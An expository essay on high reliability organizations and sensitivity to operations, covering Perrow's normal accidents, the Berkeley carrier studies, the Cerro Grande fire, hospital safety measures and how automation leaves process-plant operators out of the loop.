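# Sensitivity to operations in high reliability organizations, and how automation erodes it

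## High reliability organizations and their five traits

A high reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous, complex operations with fewer serious accidents than one would expect from its technology. The usual examples are nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, air traffic control and well-run nuclear power plants. Sensitivity to operations, one of the five traits researchers ascribe to HROs, is the habit of keeping a current, integrated picture of how the whole system is actually running. People get much of that picture from doing the work. When a process is automated, the people who used to run it watch a machine run it instead. Because the machine rarely fails, they can lose track of what it is doing well before they have to step in.

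The idea of an HRO grew out of a 1980s dispute over whether good organization can prevent accidents in such systems.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow began his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in full in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. It rests on two properties of a technology, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or expected, so its operators either cannot see the sequence of events or cannot immediately understand it. It has tight coupling when its parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly alters the rest.

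Perrow argued that in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, several small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that no one foresaw, and the coupling will spread the effects faster than the operators can work out what is happening. He called this a system accident. Each failure in it may be trivial and have its own backup. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, an entry in an online guide to safety research, a system accident differs from an ordinary component failure because the designers did not anticipate the interaction between the failures. By "normal", Perrow meant that such accidents are built into the system, not that they are frequent. He compared them to dying, which is normal although each of us does it only once.

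Every safeguard adds new parts and interactions, so Perrow thought that it could also open new routes to an accident. Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

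Perrow also did not expect management to make a complex, tightly coupled system safe. Tight coupling requires central authority and operators who follow procedures without question, because there is no time to debate, but complexity requires operators close to the trouble to be free to improvise. He saw no way for one organization to do both, and he concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic enough.

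Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazard, substitute a safer material or loosen the coupling, and these measures often make a system simpler. Their engineering argument seems right, but it doesn't resolve the organizational dilemma, to which the Berkeley research is relevant.

### The Berkeley studies

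In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organizations that had many opportunities to fail catastrophically but had not. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they began with the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

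Researchers have never quite agreed on which organizations count as high reliability organizations (HROs). In 1990, Roberts proposed counting how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not; if the count runs to tens of thousands, the organization qualifies. Rochlin later drew up a list of criteria, which Roberts reprints. An HRO cannot learn its main task by trial and error, because its first error may be catastrophic and leave no chance to try again. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity. The public will judge it to have failed if its service drops, even when nobody gets hurt, so an air traffic control system that kept every aircraft on the ground would not qualify, although it would be very safe.

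The group's findings bear fairly directly on Perrow's bind. According to Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, the organizations worked as ordinary hierarchies in routine operations, but when things became demanding, decisions moved to the people with the relevant experience and information, whatever their rank. The researchers called this "nested authority". If they described it correctly, an organization can be centralized and decentralized at different times, which Perrow's argument did not allow for. It is less clear whether that refutes him. Dulac and colleagues deny that these organizations were complex and tightly coupled in his sense, and La Porte himself warned in 1996 that the characteristics the group had found might be necessary but not sufficient.

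### Collective mindfulness and the five traits

In 1999, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reexamined the case studies to find out what people in these organizations do from moment to moment to stop small errors from growing. Their answer was collective mindfulness, which Dekker and colleagues quote them as defining by "a rich awareness of discriminatory detail and a capacity for action". Discriminatory detail distinguishes the present situation from others that look like it. The capacity for action matters just as much, because noticing something is of little use to people who cannot act on it. For Weick, reliability meant that people make sense of their circumstances in a consistent way, even though their actions have to vary with those circumstances. The five traits are the three researchers' account of that consistent way of making sense.

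In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) illustrate all five traits with a case in which the traits were mostly weak. On the evening of May 4, 2000, a crew in Bandelier National Monument, New Mexico, lit a prescribed burn, a deliberate fire meant to clear dry fuel from about 300 acres. The fire was hard to contain. Around midnight the burn boss, the person in charge on the ground, sent an exhausted crew down the mountain, which left six people to fight it. At 3:00 a.m. he asked the regional dispatch office for twenty fresh firefighters, but the dispatcher told him the request would have to wait for a supervisor who came in at 7:00. The fire escaped that afternoon, and on Sunday high winds drove it into the town of Los Alamos. In all, the Cerro Grande fire burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes and did about $1 billion of damage.

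The first trait is preoccupation with failure. People treat any lapse or near miss as a possible sign of a problem with the whole system, and they regard a long run of success as dangerous because it breeds inattention. Rewarding people who report mistakes helps sustain this vigilance. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who reported a lost tool. The report grounded every aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation for it. At Cerro Grande, people had good reason to worry about failure, as four other prescribed fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks.

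The second trait is reluctance to simplify interpretations. All organized work requires some simplification, but people in HROs are slow to treat a new event as just another case of something familiar. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a set of slides from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, reports that staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had not yet experienced every way the plant could fail, nor deduced them all. The planners at Cerro Grande, by contrast, had reduced slope, fuel and weather to a single complexity score. The burn boss used a rating scale that someone had posted on the internet by mistake, an error nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. It rated the complexity "low to moderate" when the correct rating was "moderate to high".

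The third trait is sensitivity to operations, which means paying close attention to what the system is doing now. Dekker and colleagues note that people in the Berkeley studies constantly used several channels of communication to inform one another and so keep track of the overall situation.

A commitment to resilience means assuming that some errors will get through anyway. People prepare to contain the damage and recover, by training, imagining the worst case and learning to improvise with whatever is at hand. One example from the Berkeley findings is that decision-makers in these organizations resisted new technology. The resulting mix of old and new equipment meant that work could go on even without electricity and that operators kept practising their skills.

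The last trait in the 1999 paper is underspecification of structures. The formal hierarchy deliberately leaves some flexibility about who decides, so that in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem can make the decision. Roberts reports that routine decisions stayed with the hierarchy. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed the trait deference to expertise, the name most people now use. The dispatcher at 3:00 a.m. did the reverse when he deferred to an absent supervisor over a burn boss who was looking at the fire.

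Weick and Sutcliffe group the first three traits as ways to anticipate trouble and the last two as ways to contain it. Psych Safety reads this as their reply to Perrow too, with his two properties treated as matters of degree. On this reading, people who pay this kind of attention understand more of a system's complexity and can interrupt a chain of events that tight coupling would otherwise carry through. The list has spread far beyond its origins, most of all into hospitals, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has applied it to AI. Roberts quotes Weick's complaint that an organization which has earned the honour of being an HRO may feel free to move on to other things. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, likewise describes high reliability as an ongoing process or frame of mind, not a particular structure.

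### What sensitivity to operations consists of

Dekker and colleagues quote the 1999 paper's description of sensitivity to operations as "the integrated big picture of operations in the moment". The trait is a real-time, integrated understanding of the system, and each of those words rules out something an organization could easily mistake for it.

Sensitivity to operations depends on a real-time picture. Weick and Sutcliffe write that the big picture in an HRO is less strategic and more situational than elsewhere. It shows the current state of the system, which no plan or quarterly report can supply. People who lack it manage the system as it was when someone last wrote it down. The planners at Cerro Grande finished their complexity ratings weeks before the burn, and nobody revised them on the day, most probably because no policy required it. Working from an outdated picture delays corrections.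 A small discrepancy is hard to spot but easy to fix, and it is usually much harder to fix once it becomes obvious. People with an up-to-date picture can make small adjustments continuously, while a problem is still isolated.

"Integrated" means that somebody, or a group in steady contact, has put the pieces together. Without integration, an organization can go wrong even when everyone knows their own part perfectly well. The people running the burn believed that because their plan confirmed standby crews, those crews would come when asked. The dispatch office believed it could release them only after the fire had officially escaped. When the burn boss finally got through on Friday morning, the dispatcher asked whether he was declaring an escaped fire, and he answered that he was trying to prevent one. Both sides were reading the rules sensibly. According to Weick and Sutcliffe, it is unclear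 whether the dispatcher had known at 3:00 a.m. that half the crew had left the mountain. A handful of tired people were holding a growing fire with no relief on the way, and each office knew only part of that situation.

The remaining element is "understanding". A control room can display every reading live and still have nobody in it who knows what the readings mean. On the Thursday night, the crew tried to create a barrier by burning a narrow strip around the edge of the area and then putting it out. The inner edge of the strip would not go out, so they let it burn inward. They seem not to have realized that the fire was more active than the plan assumed, or that by letting it burn they had given up the option of calling off the whole operation. The space shuttle *Columbia* is a starker example. In January 2003, debris struck its left wing 82 seconds into the launch. Observers saw the strike,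 but NASA's managers wrongly classed it as "almost in-family", meaning an event that they had largely analysed and understood. Weick and Sutcliffe discuss the episode under simplification, which overlaps with sensitivity to operations here.

Anyone who knows how the Cerro Grande fire ended can find a missing trait behind almost any decision that preceded it, and the official board of inquiry judged that the decisions were not unreasonable given what people knew before the burn. The case therefore illustrates sensitivity to operations but cannot show that having it would have saved Los Alamos. Still, the board's finding places the weakness more in what people knew than in how they reasoned from it, and sensitivity to operations is supposed to supply knowledge of the state of the system.

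The third edition of the book, in the chapter that appears as O'Reilly's *Principle 3*, places the front line at every level of an organization, so senior people need sensitivity to operations too. One example is a chief surgeon who is watching the bleeding and tells a rattled resident to put a finger on the vessel rather than waste time hunting for the cauterizing instrument.

### Why the other four traits depend on it

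The other four traits depend on sensitivity to operations. People who are preoccupied with failure need a current view of the work to notice weak signs of it. Without that view, they can worry only about old accidents and imagined ones. Reluctance to simplify also depends on it, because people doubt a familiar category when they notice a detail in the operation that does not fit. Resilience requires recovery to start from the system's actual state. By late Friday morning, the remaining firefighters had been working for close to thirty hours, and a plan that relied on them as a crew no longer matched their condition. Deference to expertise requires people to know where the problem is and who is close to it, so that they can pass the decision to the right person.

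Sensitivity to operations also depends on the other traits. Weick and Sutcliffe stress that nobody can form a big picture of operations if others withhold symptoms out of fear, ignorance or indifference. The sailor's commendation is an example of preoccupation with failure, but it also keeps information flowing into the shared picture. Sensitivity to operations is therefore not simply the foundation of the other traits, but when people lose the shared picture, they have nothing current to apply those traits to, however sincerely they hold to them. This argument rests on what the traits mean, and the early case studies did not measure it.

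People can lose track of an operation by relying on an expert, which looks like good practice. Paul Gleason, a firefighter with a legendary reputation, took over as burn boss on Friday morning. Weick and Sutcliffe raise the possibility, which they call remote, that others on the scene then watched the fire less closely because they assumed someone of his stature would catch any problem. Gleason knew that he could miss things, but the people around him may still have discounted their own impressions.

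### Situation awareness

Psychologists have a separate term, situation awareness, for one person's grasp of what is going on. In a discussion of combat decision making, the National Academies call Mica Endsley's 1988 definition perhaps the most succinct of many. It has three levels, each of which depends on the one before. A person perceives the elements of the situation, then understands what they mean, then projects what they will do in the near future. A driver reaches the first level by seeing brake lights ahead, the second by realizing that the whole lane is stopping, and the third by expecting the lorry behind to need more room than it has.

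Sensitivity to operations borrows the structure of situation awareness. In Traficom's summary, a reliable organization deploys its resources so that people can see what is happening, understand what it means and predict how it will develop in the near future. But situation awareness is one person's state at a given moment, while sensitivity to operations is a set of habits by which many people produce such states, combine them and act on them. Dekker and colleagues keep the two apart because any individual has a limited range and a shifting focus, so people have to build the big picture together.

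One person can understand a situation well while the organization fails to respond to it. The burn boss on the telephone could see the fire, understood that it was outrunning the plan, and asked for help because he could project what would follow. By Endsley's definition, his awareness was good at all three levels. But what he knew changed nothing at the other end of the line, and the organization did not respond to the state of its own fire. Conversely, one person in a well-organized crew may lose track for a minute, and the others notice and fill in.

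### Supervisory control and being out of the loop

Roberts lists management by exception among the early Berkeley findings. Managers leave operational decisions to people nearer the work, monitor those decisions, and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong. This is demanding because managers have to understand work that someone else is doing. They can at least ask that person what they are doing, and a worried subordinate may speak up first.

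In supervisory control, a person oversees an automatic system as they would a subordinate, and steps in when needed. With satellite navigation, for example, the driver enters a destination and the device selects every turn. She checks that the directions look sensible and overrules them if they lead towards a closed road. For most journeys this works better than a paper map, and it leaves her with attention to spare for the traffic.

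Suppose a driver's navigation device fails after forty minutes, in the middle of a city she does not know. Although she has driven the whole way herself, she may not be able to say which direction she came from, which main road she last crossed or where the river is. A driver who had planned the route from a map would know these things without having tried to memorize them, because they would have needed them to choose the turns. The first driver is out of the loop, meaning that she has stopped taking part in the control of the route and so lacks the knowledge she needs to take it back. Her eyesight and intelligence are unimpaired, and she may well have been paying attention. In Endsley's terms, she can still perceive the street signs, but she knows little that she can connect them to, so she cannot comprehend where she is or project where the next turn will lead.

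A driver on a quiet street can pull over and work out what is happening, but the operator of a tightly coupled system usually cannot, because the process keeps changing while the operator is still trying to find out what state it is in.

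## Aircraft carriers: how a crew keeps a shared picture of operations

Flight operations at sea left the least room for error of any work the Berkeley group observed. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes these operations on two nuclear-powered carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. One senior officer told the researchers to picture San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, aircraft taking off and landing at the same time, salt water and oil over everything, and a crew of twenty-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aircraft close up. A carrier also replaces half its officers every year and nearly its whole crew every forty months, so long acquaintance cannot explain how crew members keep track of one another.

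### One landing

A carrier's deck is too short for a jet to stop on its brakes, so the aircraft trails a hook that catches a steel cable stretched across the deck. Arresting-gear engines below deck resist the cable as it runs out, and the crew must set that resistance to match the aircraft's weight. If they set it for a heavier aircraft than the one landing, the cable can tear the hook out. If they set it for a lighter one, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. On a busy day the crew makes between 600 and 1,000 of these settings.

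As each aircraft comes in, the crew identifies its weight and speed, and four teams in separate compartments each set one arresting-gear engine by hand. People repeat the settings in the control tower and at the station of the landing signal officer, who guides the pilot down from beside the landing area. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening on the same circuit.

Almost everyone involved in the landing takes part in a constant loop of talk and verification on several channels at once. Rochlin and colleagues at first heard this as incoherent chatter. Over time they realized that experienced sailors knew how a normal landing sounds and reacted almost instantly to anything that didn't fit, without really following the chatter as conversation. A setter who mishears a weight may have no reason to doubt it, but when he repeats it aloud, someone elsewhere in the ship can notice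 that it is wrong for that aircraft.

Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations at once, without asking anyone, if he sees good reason to. His superiors may criticize the decision afterwards, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right. Without this rule, a sailor who spotted a danger would have to persuade a superior in the seconds before an aircraft landed.

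Some of the equipment is surprisingly simple. Operators who read sophisticated radar write down the data with grease pencils, and sailors set and check the indicators for the arresting cables mechanically. The Navy resists new technology, as the Berkeley group found such organizations do, but Rochlin and colleagues describe this resistance as selective, since the Navy tends to change a procedure only after some unit has proved the improvement at sea. They admit that this caution is hard to distinguish from tradition. Although they do not claim this, the grease pencil may also help operators keep the picture in their heads, because an operator has to take in a radar contact before writing it down.

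### A million settings

In April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, the *Enterprise* made her 250,000th arrested landing. With four engines to set for each landing, that comes to about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. This is impressive, but it gives only a rough idea of the true error rate. A ship that lost an average of three aircraft per million settings would still have about a one in twenty chance of losing none in its first million.

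For a better estimate, Rochlin and colleagues asked experienced petty officers and boatswains about the whole US fleet. They recalled perhaps six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. The researchers put the chance of an uncorrected wrong setting with serious consequences at about one in a million, which they compare to the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight. The estimate relies on memories of rare events on many ships, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even then, the error rate would be very low for a task that people do by hand.

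The estimate covers only the errors that nobody caught. The Navy does not count a wrong setting as a reportable incident if someone catches it in time, so nobody records how often the setters err or how many of their errors the listeners catch. The constant talk adds little if setters almost never make mistakes, but it keeps aircraft out of the sea if they make them every day. The researchers' observations favour the second possibility, but they have no count to support it.

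### Why the checks have to be independent

Some invented numbers illustrate how ordinary people could reach such a low rate together. Suppose a setter makes a mistake once in 1,000 settings, and two people are listening, each of whom misses one mistake in 30. If they miss independently of each other, a wrong setting gets past both of them at a rate of

1/1,000 × 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900,000,

or about 1.1 in a million. Nobody in this example is remarkably careful. The inputs were picked to land near the Navy's figure, so the match is not evidence about real crews, but the example is useful for asking what happens when the listeners stop being independent.

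Suppose both listeners now check the setting against the same display, and whatever leads one of them to miss a mistake leads the other to miss it too. The second listener then catches nothing the first one missed, and the accident rate becomes 1/1,000 × 1/30, or about 33 in a million. That is thirty times the original rate, with the same number of people on the circuit. Even if only a tenth of each listener's misses come from a cause they share, the rate is about 4.2 in a million, nearly four times the original. An organization that only counts its checkers would notice no difference between these cases.

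The carrier's layout protects some of this independence. Because separate teams set the four engines in separate compartments, Rochlin and colleagues reason that all four can go wrong together only through the tower, where the ship has further cross-checks. The tower is therefore the weak point. If it gave out the wrong weight, even careful teams would set all four engines to the same wrong value, and their agreement would look reassuring.

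False reassurance of this kind contributed to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-authors, three of whom also wrote the critique by Dulac and colleagues, discuss it in a longer treatment of the same dispute, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). According to the paper, the shuttle had a second O-ring seal to back up the first, but the failure of the first caused the second to fail. The backup had also made managers more willing to launch in cold weather, since they believed the shuttle would survive the loss of one seal.

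### How a changing crew learns the picture

A listener can catch a wrong setting only if he has some idea of the right one. Rochlin and colleagues credit the *Enterprise*'s record partly to the crew's familiarity with one another's jobs. Most officers, and a fair proportion of senior enlisted men, knew several tasks besides their own and could do them in an emergency. They learned these tasks mostly at sea. The manuals describe individual tasks in great detail but rarely explain how they fit together, and the formal rules mostly forbid actions that have gone badly before.

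The researchers argue that the turnover helps to preserve this knowledge, because a ship that is always receiving new people has to train all the time. Everyone except the most junior is teaching as well as learning. A typical lieutenant commander is trying to master his present job, train his juniors and learn about his next post, while long-serving chief petty officers carry knowledge from ship to ship. New officers question the routine and old chiefs defend it, so people keep re-examining details that a settled crew might stop noticing. The researchers concede that turnover also loses individual improvements before the ship can absorb them. Their argument is plausible, but they had no settled carrier crew to compare, and it would be easy to argue instead that serving together for ten years helps a crew preserve what it knows.

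The value of the practice is clearer when it is interrupted. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's workup, the period of training before a deployment. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers judged the risks to people and equipment to be visibly higher.

On another carrier, fresh from the shipyard, the first crew could not arrange aircraft on the deck well. The officer in charge plans these movements on a scale model, which sat at right angles to the real deck and blocked the view from his only window. He had all the information he needed, but he had to rotate it in his head before he could use it. Arranging the deck is harder than it sounds. One of the researchers tried it on a model and jammed the aircraft together so tightly that a real crew would have had to push one over the side.

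### Who has the bubble?

Sailors say that someone "has the bubble" when that person holds the integrated picture of operations in their head. The phrase is the subtitle of Roberts and Rousseau's *Research in nearly failure-free, high-reliability organizations* (1989), which covers how to study such organizations. The phrase suggests that one person at a time, or a small group, holds the picture.

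The Combat Direction Center, the room where the crew directs the ship's fighting, fits this view fairly well. Relatively junior officers make crucial decisions there, in a single vulnerable place. Senior officers oversee them even in calm periods, and several other people are "just watching", which means following each other's jobs or monitoring the situation from another part of the ship. Each task in the room also has a backup elsewhere. For example, a radar aircraft or another ship can take over the control of fighters. So a few people keep track of the whole situation, and others follow it closely enough to help if they lose track. Rochlin later studied how people do this in computerized command centers.

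Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, attribute the shared picture to the crew as a whole. In what they call heedful interrelating, each person contributes an action (contribution), understands that the system consists of connected actions by themselves and others (representation), and fits their own action to what the joint task needs (subordination). For instance, a sailor setting an arresting-gear engine contributes the setting. He has a representation of the landing if he knows that the tower is waiting for his report while the aircraft approaches. He subordinates his action to the landing if he reports when the tower needs the information, in the form it expects, even if another moment would suit him better.

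The term "heedful" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and describes acting carefully, critically and attentively. A sailor could make the same report heedfully or out of habit, with no thought for who is listening, and on most days nobody would notice the difference. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts predict that errors will fall as people interrelate more heedfully and understand events more fully. They also distinguish how well a group has developed from how heedful it is, so a crew that has worked together for years may still go through its routines heedlessly.

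In their 1987 article, Rochlin and colleagues give the crew-wide view some support, writing that nobody, on or off the ship, can know the content and sequence of every task that flight operations require. The *Carl Vinson* ran into this problem with a computer system called ZOG. To work as intended, ZOG required people to enter almost complete knowledge of how the ship ran, which nobody had. Weick goes further in an essay on the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire, writing that each member of a group can rebuild the whole group in imagination and take over any vacant role. This is probably true of a chief petty officer with fifteen years at sea, but not of a recruit in his first month.

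The two views are compatible because the picture has more than one use. To catch a wrong setting, a listener needs to know only a small part of the operation well, and a dozen such listeners will catch things that no single officer could. But an officer deciding whether to keep landing aircraft or send them elsewhere needs the parts combined. That officer's picture depends on other people's reports, and it will go out of date if they stop reporting heedfully, perhaps without the officer noticing. A crew with excellent local knowledge and nobody to combine it would be in the same position as the two offices at Cerro Grande.

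The views do disagree about what a ship loses when a machine replaces some of the people on the circuit. If a few officers hold the picture, the Navy can remove the sailors who supply them with data, provided the same data still arrive. On Weick and Roberts's account, those sailors' understanding of the landing was part of the picture, so some of it is lost without them even if every number still reaches the tower. Their account seems to me more convincing, because the listeners also compared each number they passed along with what they expected.

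### Objections to the research

The carrier studies show that certain practices and a very good safety record existed on the same ships, but it is much harder to show that the practices caused the record. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, confirms that the Berkeley group never meant to compare its chosen successes with a wider sample. Leveson and colleagues object that this is selecting on the dependent variable, since researchers who look only at successes cannot tell whether the failures were doing the same things. For example, crews in a navy that lost many more aircraft might talk just as much over their circuits.

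The group's focus on successes is partly defensible because the researchers wanted to understand the apparent exceptions to Perrow's theory. Rochlin wrote in 1996 that they had not gone aboard to make things work better. This defence does not cover people who later turned the findings into a list of traits for other organizations to adopt.

The *Enterprise* offers one comparison, which the 1987 article leaves in its notes. Not long before its 250,000th landing, the ship ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suggest that the grounding may have been partly due to a demanding exercise that combined parts of two usually separate ones. They also note that the navigation bridge works under more formal and traditional rules than the flight deck, and that Roberts thought it would benefit from something like the deck sailor's duty to stop operations. The ship therefore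 had a serious accident under the bridge's stricter rules, despite a superb record on the flight deck, where any sailor could call a halt. One grounding proves very little, but the research needed many more comparisons of this kind.

Perrow also accused the group of "going native", or getting too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. Some details from Bourrier make the charge understandable. La Porte had been a Marine attack pilot, and over three years the team went to sea for five to ten days at a time and learned jobs on the ships. Their 1987 article appeared in a naval journal and thanked the Navy as a "gracious host". But the researchers took different stations around the ship to reduce individual bias, and they reported the shortened workup and the grounding to readers who might have preferred not to hear about them. Perrow's method also had a weakness, because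 he worked from documents written after accidents, when the causes look clearer than they did at the time. Bourrier acknowledges that the group published little about how it did its fieldwork, so the charge is hard to settle.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined near misses in the handling of US nuclear weapons and presented Perrow's theory and the Berkeley group's as rivals, one pessimistic and the other optimistic. La Porte replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994) that the two were not competing and that his group's work could be seen as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow did not accept this. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to him, reports that he still considered normal accidents inevitable, even in organizations that follow high reliability practices.

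It is unclear what evidence could settle this dispute. Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's near misses can be read as lucky escapes or as proof that the defences held. Perrow conceded that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. If so, someone could always conclude from a good safety record that the system had been less dangerous than it looked.

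Leveson's own objections are more useful, because they specify conditions under which the carrier practices should work. The researchers watched peacetime operations, when a captain could delay, divert or cancel flights without serious consequences. In war, speed and the aims of the wider campaign would compete with safety. The junior sailor also has authority only to stop a landing, and stopping one almost always leaves the aircraft safer. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and Leveson and colleagues report near misses of this kind. When stopping can also be dangerous, the person who decides to stop needs to know much more about the rest of the system.

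They also argue that the theory confuses reliability with safety. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although all its parts worked as specified. Its landing legs produced a normal burst of noise when they unfolded, and the software treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines. On a carrier, people who listen for departures from the routine can catch a setter's slip, but if the routine itself contains a mistake, they will hear nothing unusual until a landing goes wrong.

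In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in HROs know almost everything technical about their work, and that their processes are stable and well understood. Leveson and colleagues reply that such knowledge makes an organization comparatively easy to run safely, and that most organizations with dangerous technology do not have it. They perhaps overstate how static the carriers were. From the late 1940s the Navy introduced jets, angled decks and new landing systems, and crews had to relearn much of their work each time. But the changes came over many years, and crews had time at sea to practise them.

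### Measuring the traits in hospitals

One way around the selection problem is to measure the same habits in many similar workplaces, good and bad, and see whether the safer ones have more of them. Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe tried this with hospital nursing units in *The Safety Organizing Scale* (2007). Nurses used a questionnaire to report how far people on their unit showed the habits expected from the five traits. One item, close to sensitivity to operations, was whether nurses discussed what to look out for when handing over a patient. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months.

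The hospital study has the variation that the carrier studies lacked, and it measured the habits before it counted the errors. However, it counted only the errors that nurses reported, and a unit that is preoccupied with failure ought to report more of its errors than a careless one. This could have hidden part of a real benefit. The study could also have overstated the benefit, because a well-staffed unit with a good manager might have both better habits and fewer falls without one causing the other. The scale also combines all the habits into a single score, so the separate contribution of sensitivity to operations can't be measured.

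Bourrier doubts that the health system is or ever will be an HRO, partly because hospitals work so differently from airlines and nuclear plants. She may be right about the label, but a nurse who hears at handover that a patient has been unsteady on his feet can still prevent a fall.

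## Automated process plants: why the monitor loses the picture

Carrier crews form their picture of a landing by taking part in it. In chemical plants, refineries and power stations, automation has removed much of that participation. Operators once adjusted the process with valve handles that stuck through the control room wall, according to Chemical Processing's *Tasks to Activities*. *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* describes quiet as the first thing a visitor notices in a modern control room. Operators watch diagrams of pipes and valves on their screens and talk in low voices.

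In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes operators worse at the two tasks it usually leaves them, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest. Bainbridge called this an irony, by which she meant a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

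An imaginary plant illustrates her argument. A feed tank passes 100 litres of liquid a minute to a reactor and has to stay about half full. Before automation, an operator keeps it at that level by adjusting the inlet valve. After automation, a controller reads the level and adjusts the valve while the operator watches.

### What a manual operator carries in her head

Bainbridge had already studied how people run a slow industrial process by hand. For *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974), she asked experienced operators and university students to think aloud while they shared out electricity among five steel furnaces in a computer simulation. The steelworks paid heavily if it used more than a fixed amount in any half hour, but using less meant making less steel. Furnaces needed far more power at some stages than at others. Cutting the power whenever usage ran high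 was often unnecessary, because a furnace would soon finish a demanding stage and usage would fall anyway.

The task needed only nine or ten control actions an hour. Between actions, the experienced operators mentally reviewed each furnace, noting its current stage, what came next and how that would change the total. If a coming change looked troublesome, they chose their response in advance. They often relied on this mental picture instead of reading the panel again. Beginners reacted to errors as they appeared and only slowly learned to take future events into account.

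The picture therefore consisted largely of predictions and decisions, which a display of current readings does not show. Bainbridge also cites John Beishon's study of baking ovens, in which the operator kept a running list of events and jobs for the next half hour to an hour.

Thinking aloud gives an incomplete record of thought, and the operators and the students differed little on the overall measures of control. The study is good evidence that operators form such a picture, but weaker evidence that it improved their control. Some experienced operators also failed to update their predictions and acted on outdated ones.

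### What the operator loses

The first loss is manual skill. Suppose an operator has to raise the level in the feed tank from 50% to 60%. Studies cited by Bainbridge found that experienced operators make such a change smoothly, with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that the ability to judge when and how much to adjust the valve fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. When the level swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the valve, and correcting mistakes adds to her work. Bainbridge cited no studies that followed operators as they lost the skill.

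Knowledge of the process is lost in a different way. An operator who has worked the valve for years might know that the tank fills slowly on cold mornings, or that a surge in the reactor always follows a particular change in the feed. Bainbridge argued that people learn such things by acting and seeing the result, and that they recall them quickly only if they use them often. Someone who hears the same facts in a classroom will probably not understand or remember much of them. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned under manual control, but their successors never learn it. In 1983 this argument rested mostly on what psychologists knew about memory, and Bainbridge reported only "some concern" that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators.

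An operator can lose track of what the process is doing within a single shift, even if her skill and knowledge are intact. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. She cited no study for this figure, though it fits what she and Beishon had seen of operators' planning. An operator who must take over because of an alarm doesn't have that time. She has to act on the little information she can take in immediately, and can draw on a wider understanding of the plant only once she has had time to check and think.

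Operators find it hard to pass on their picture of the plant even to another person. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013), in *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield*, report that failures of communication between shifts have continued to contribute significantly to major industrial accidents since the Piper Alpha disaster. An outgoing operator can at least mention that a pump has sounded odd since lunch, whereas an automatic controller that disconnects leaves the operator with only the readings.

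### A slow leak under manual and automatic control

The feed tank, with invented numbers, shows how these losses combine with a fault. The tank holds 1,000 litres, its inlet valve can pass at most 130 litres a minute, and an alarm sounds when the level falls to 30%. A crack opens near the bottom, and the leak grows steadily by one litre a minute every ten minutes, so after *t* minutes it is *t*/10 litres a minute and the total leaked is *t*²/20 litres.

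If nobody touches the valve, the level falls by five percentage points in about 32 minutes. The manual operator sees this and opens the valve enough to stop the fall. Because the leak is still growing, she has to do the same 32 minutes later, and again after that.

| Time since the leak began | Leak, litres a minute | What the manual operator knows | What the monitoring operator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
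| 32 minutes | 3 | The level has dropped, and she has opened the valve to hold it | The level is at 50% |
| 1 hour 35 minutes | 9.5 | She has made three corrections in the same direction, and more is going in than the reactor receives | The level is at 50%; the valve is further open, if she looks |
| 5 hours | 30 | She has had hours to send someone to look at the tank | The level is at 50%; the valve is fully open, if she looks |
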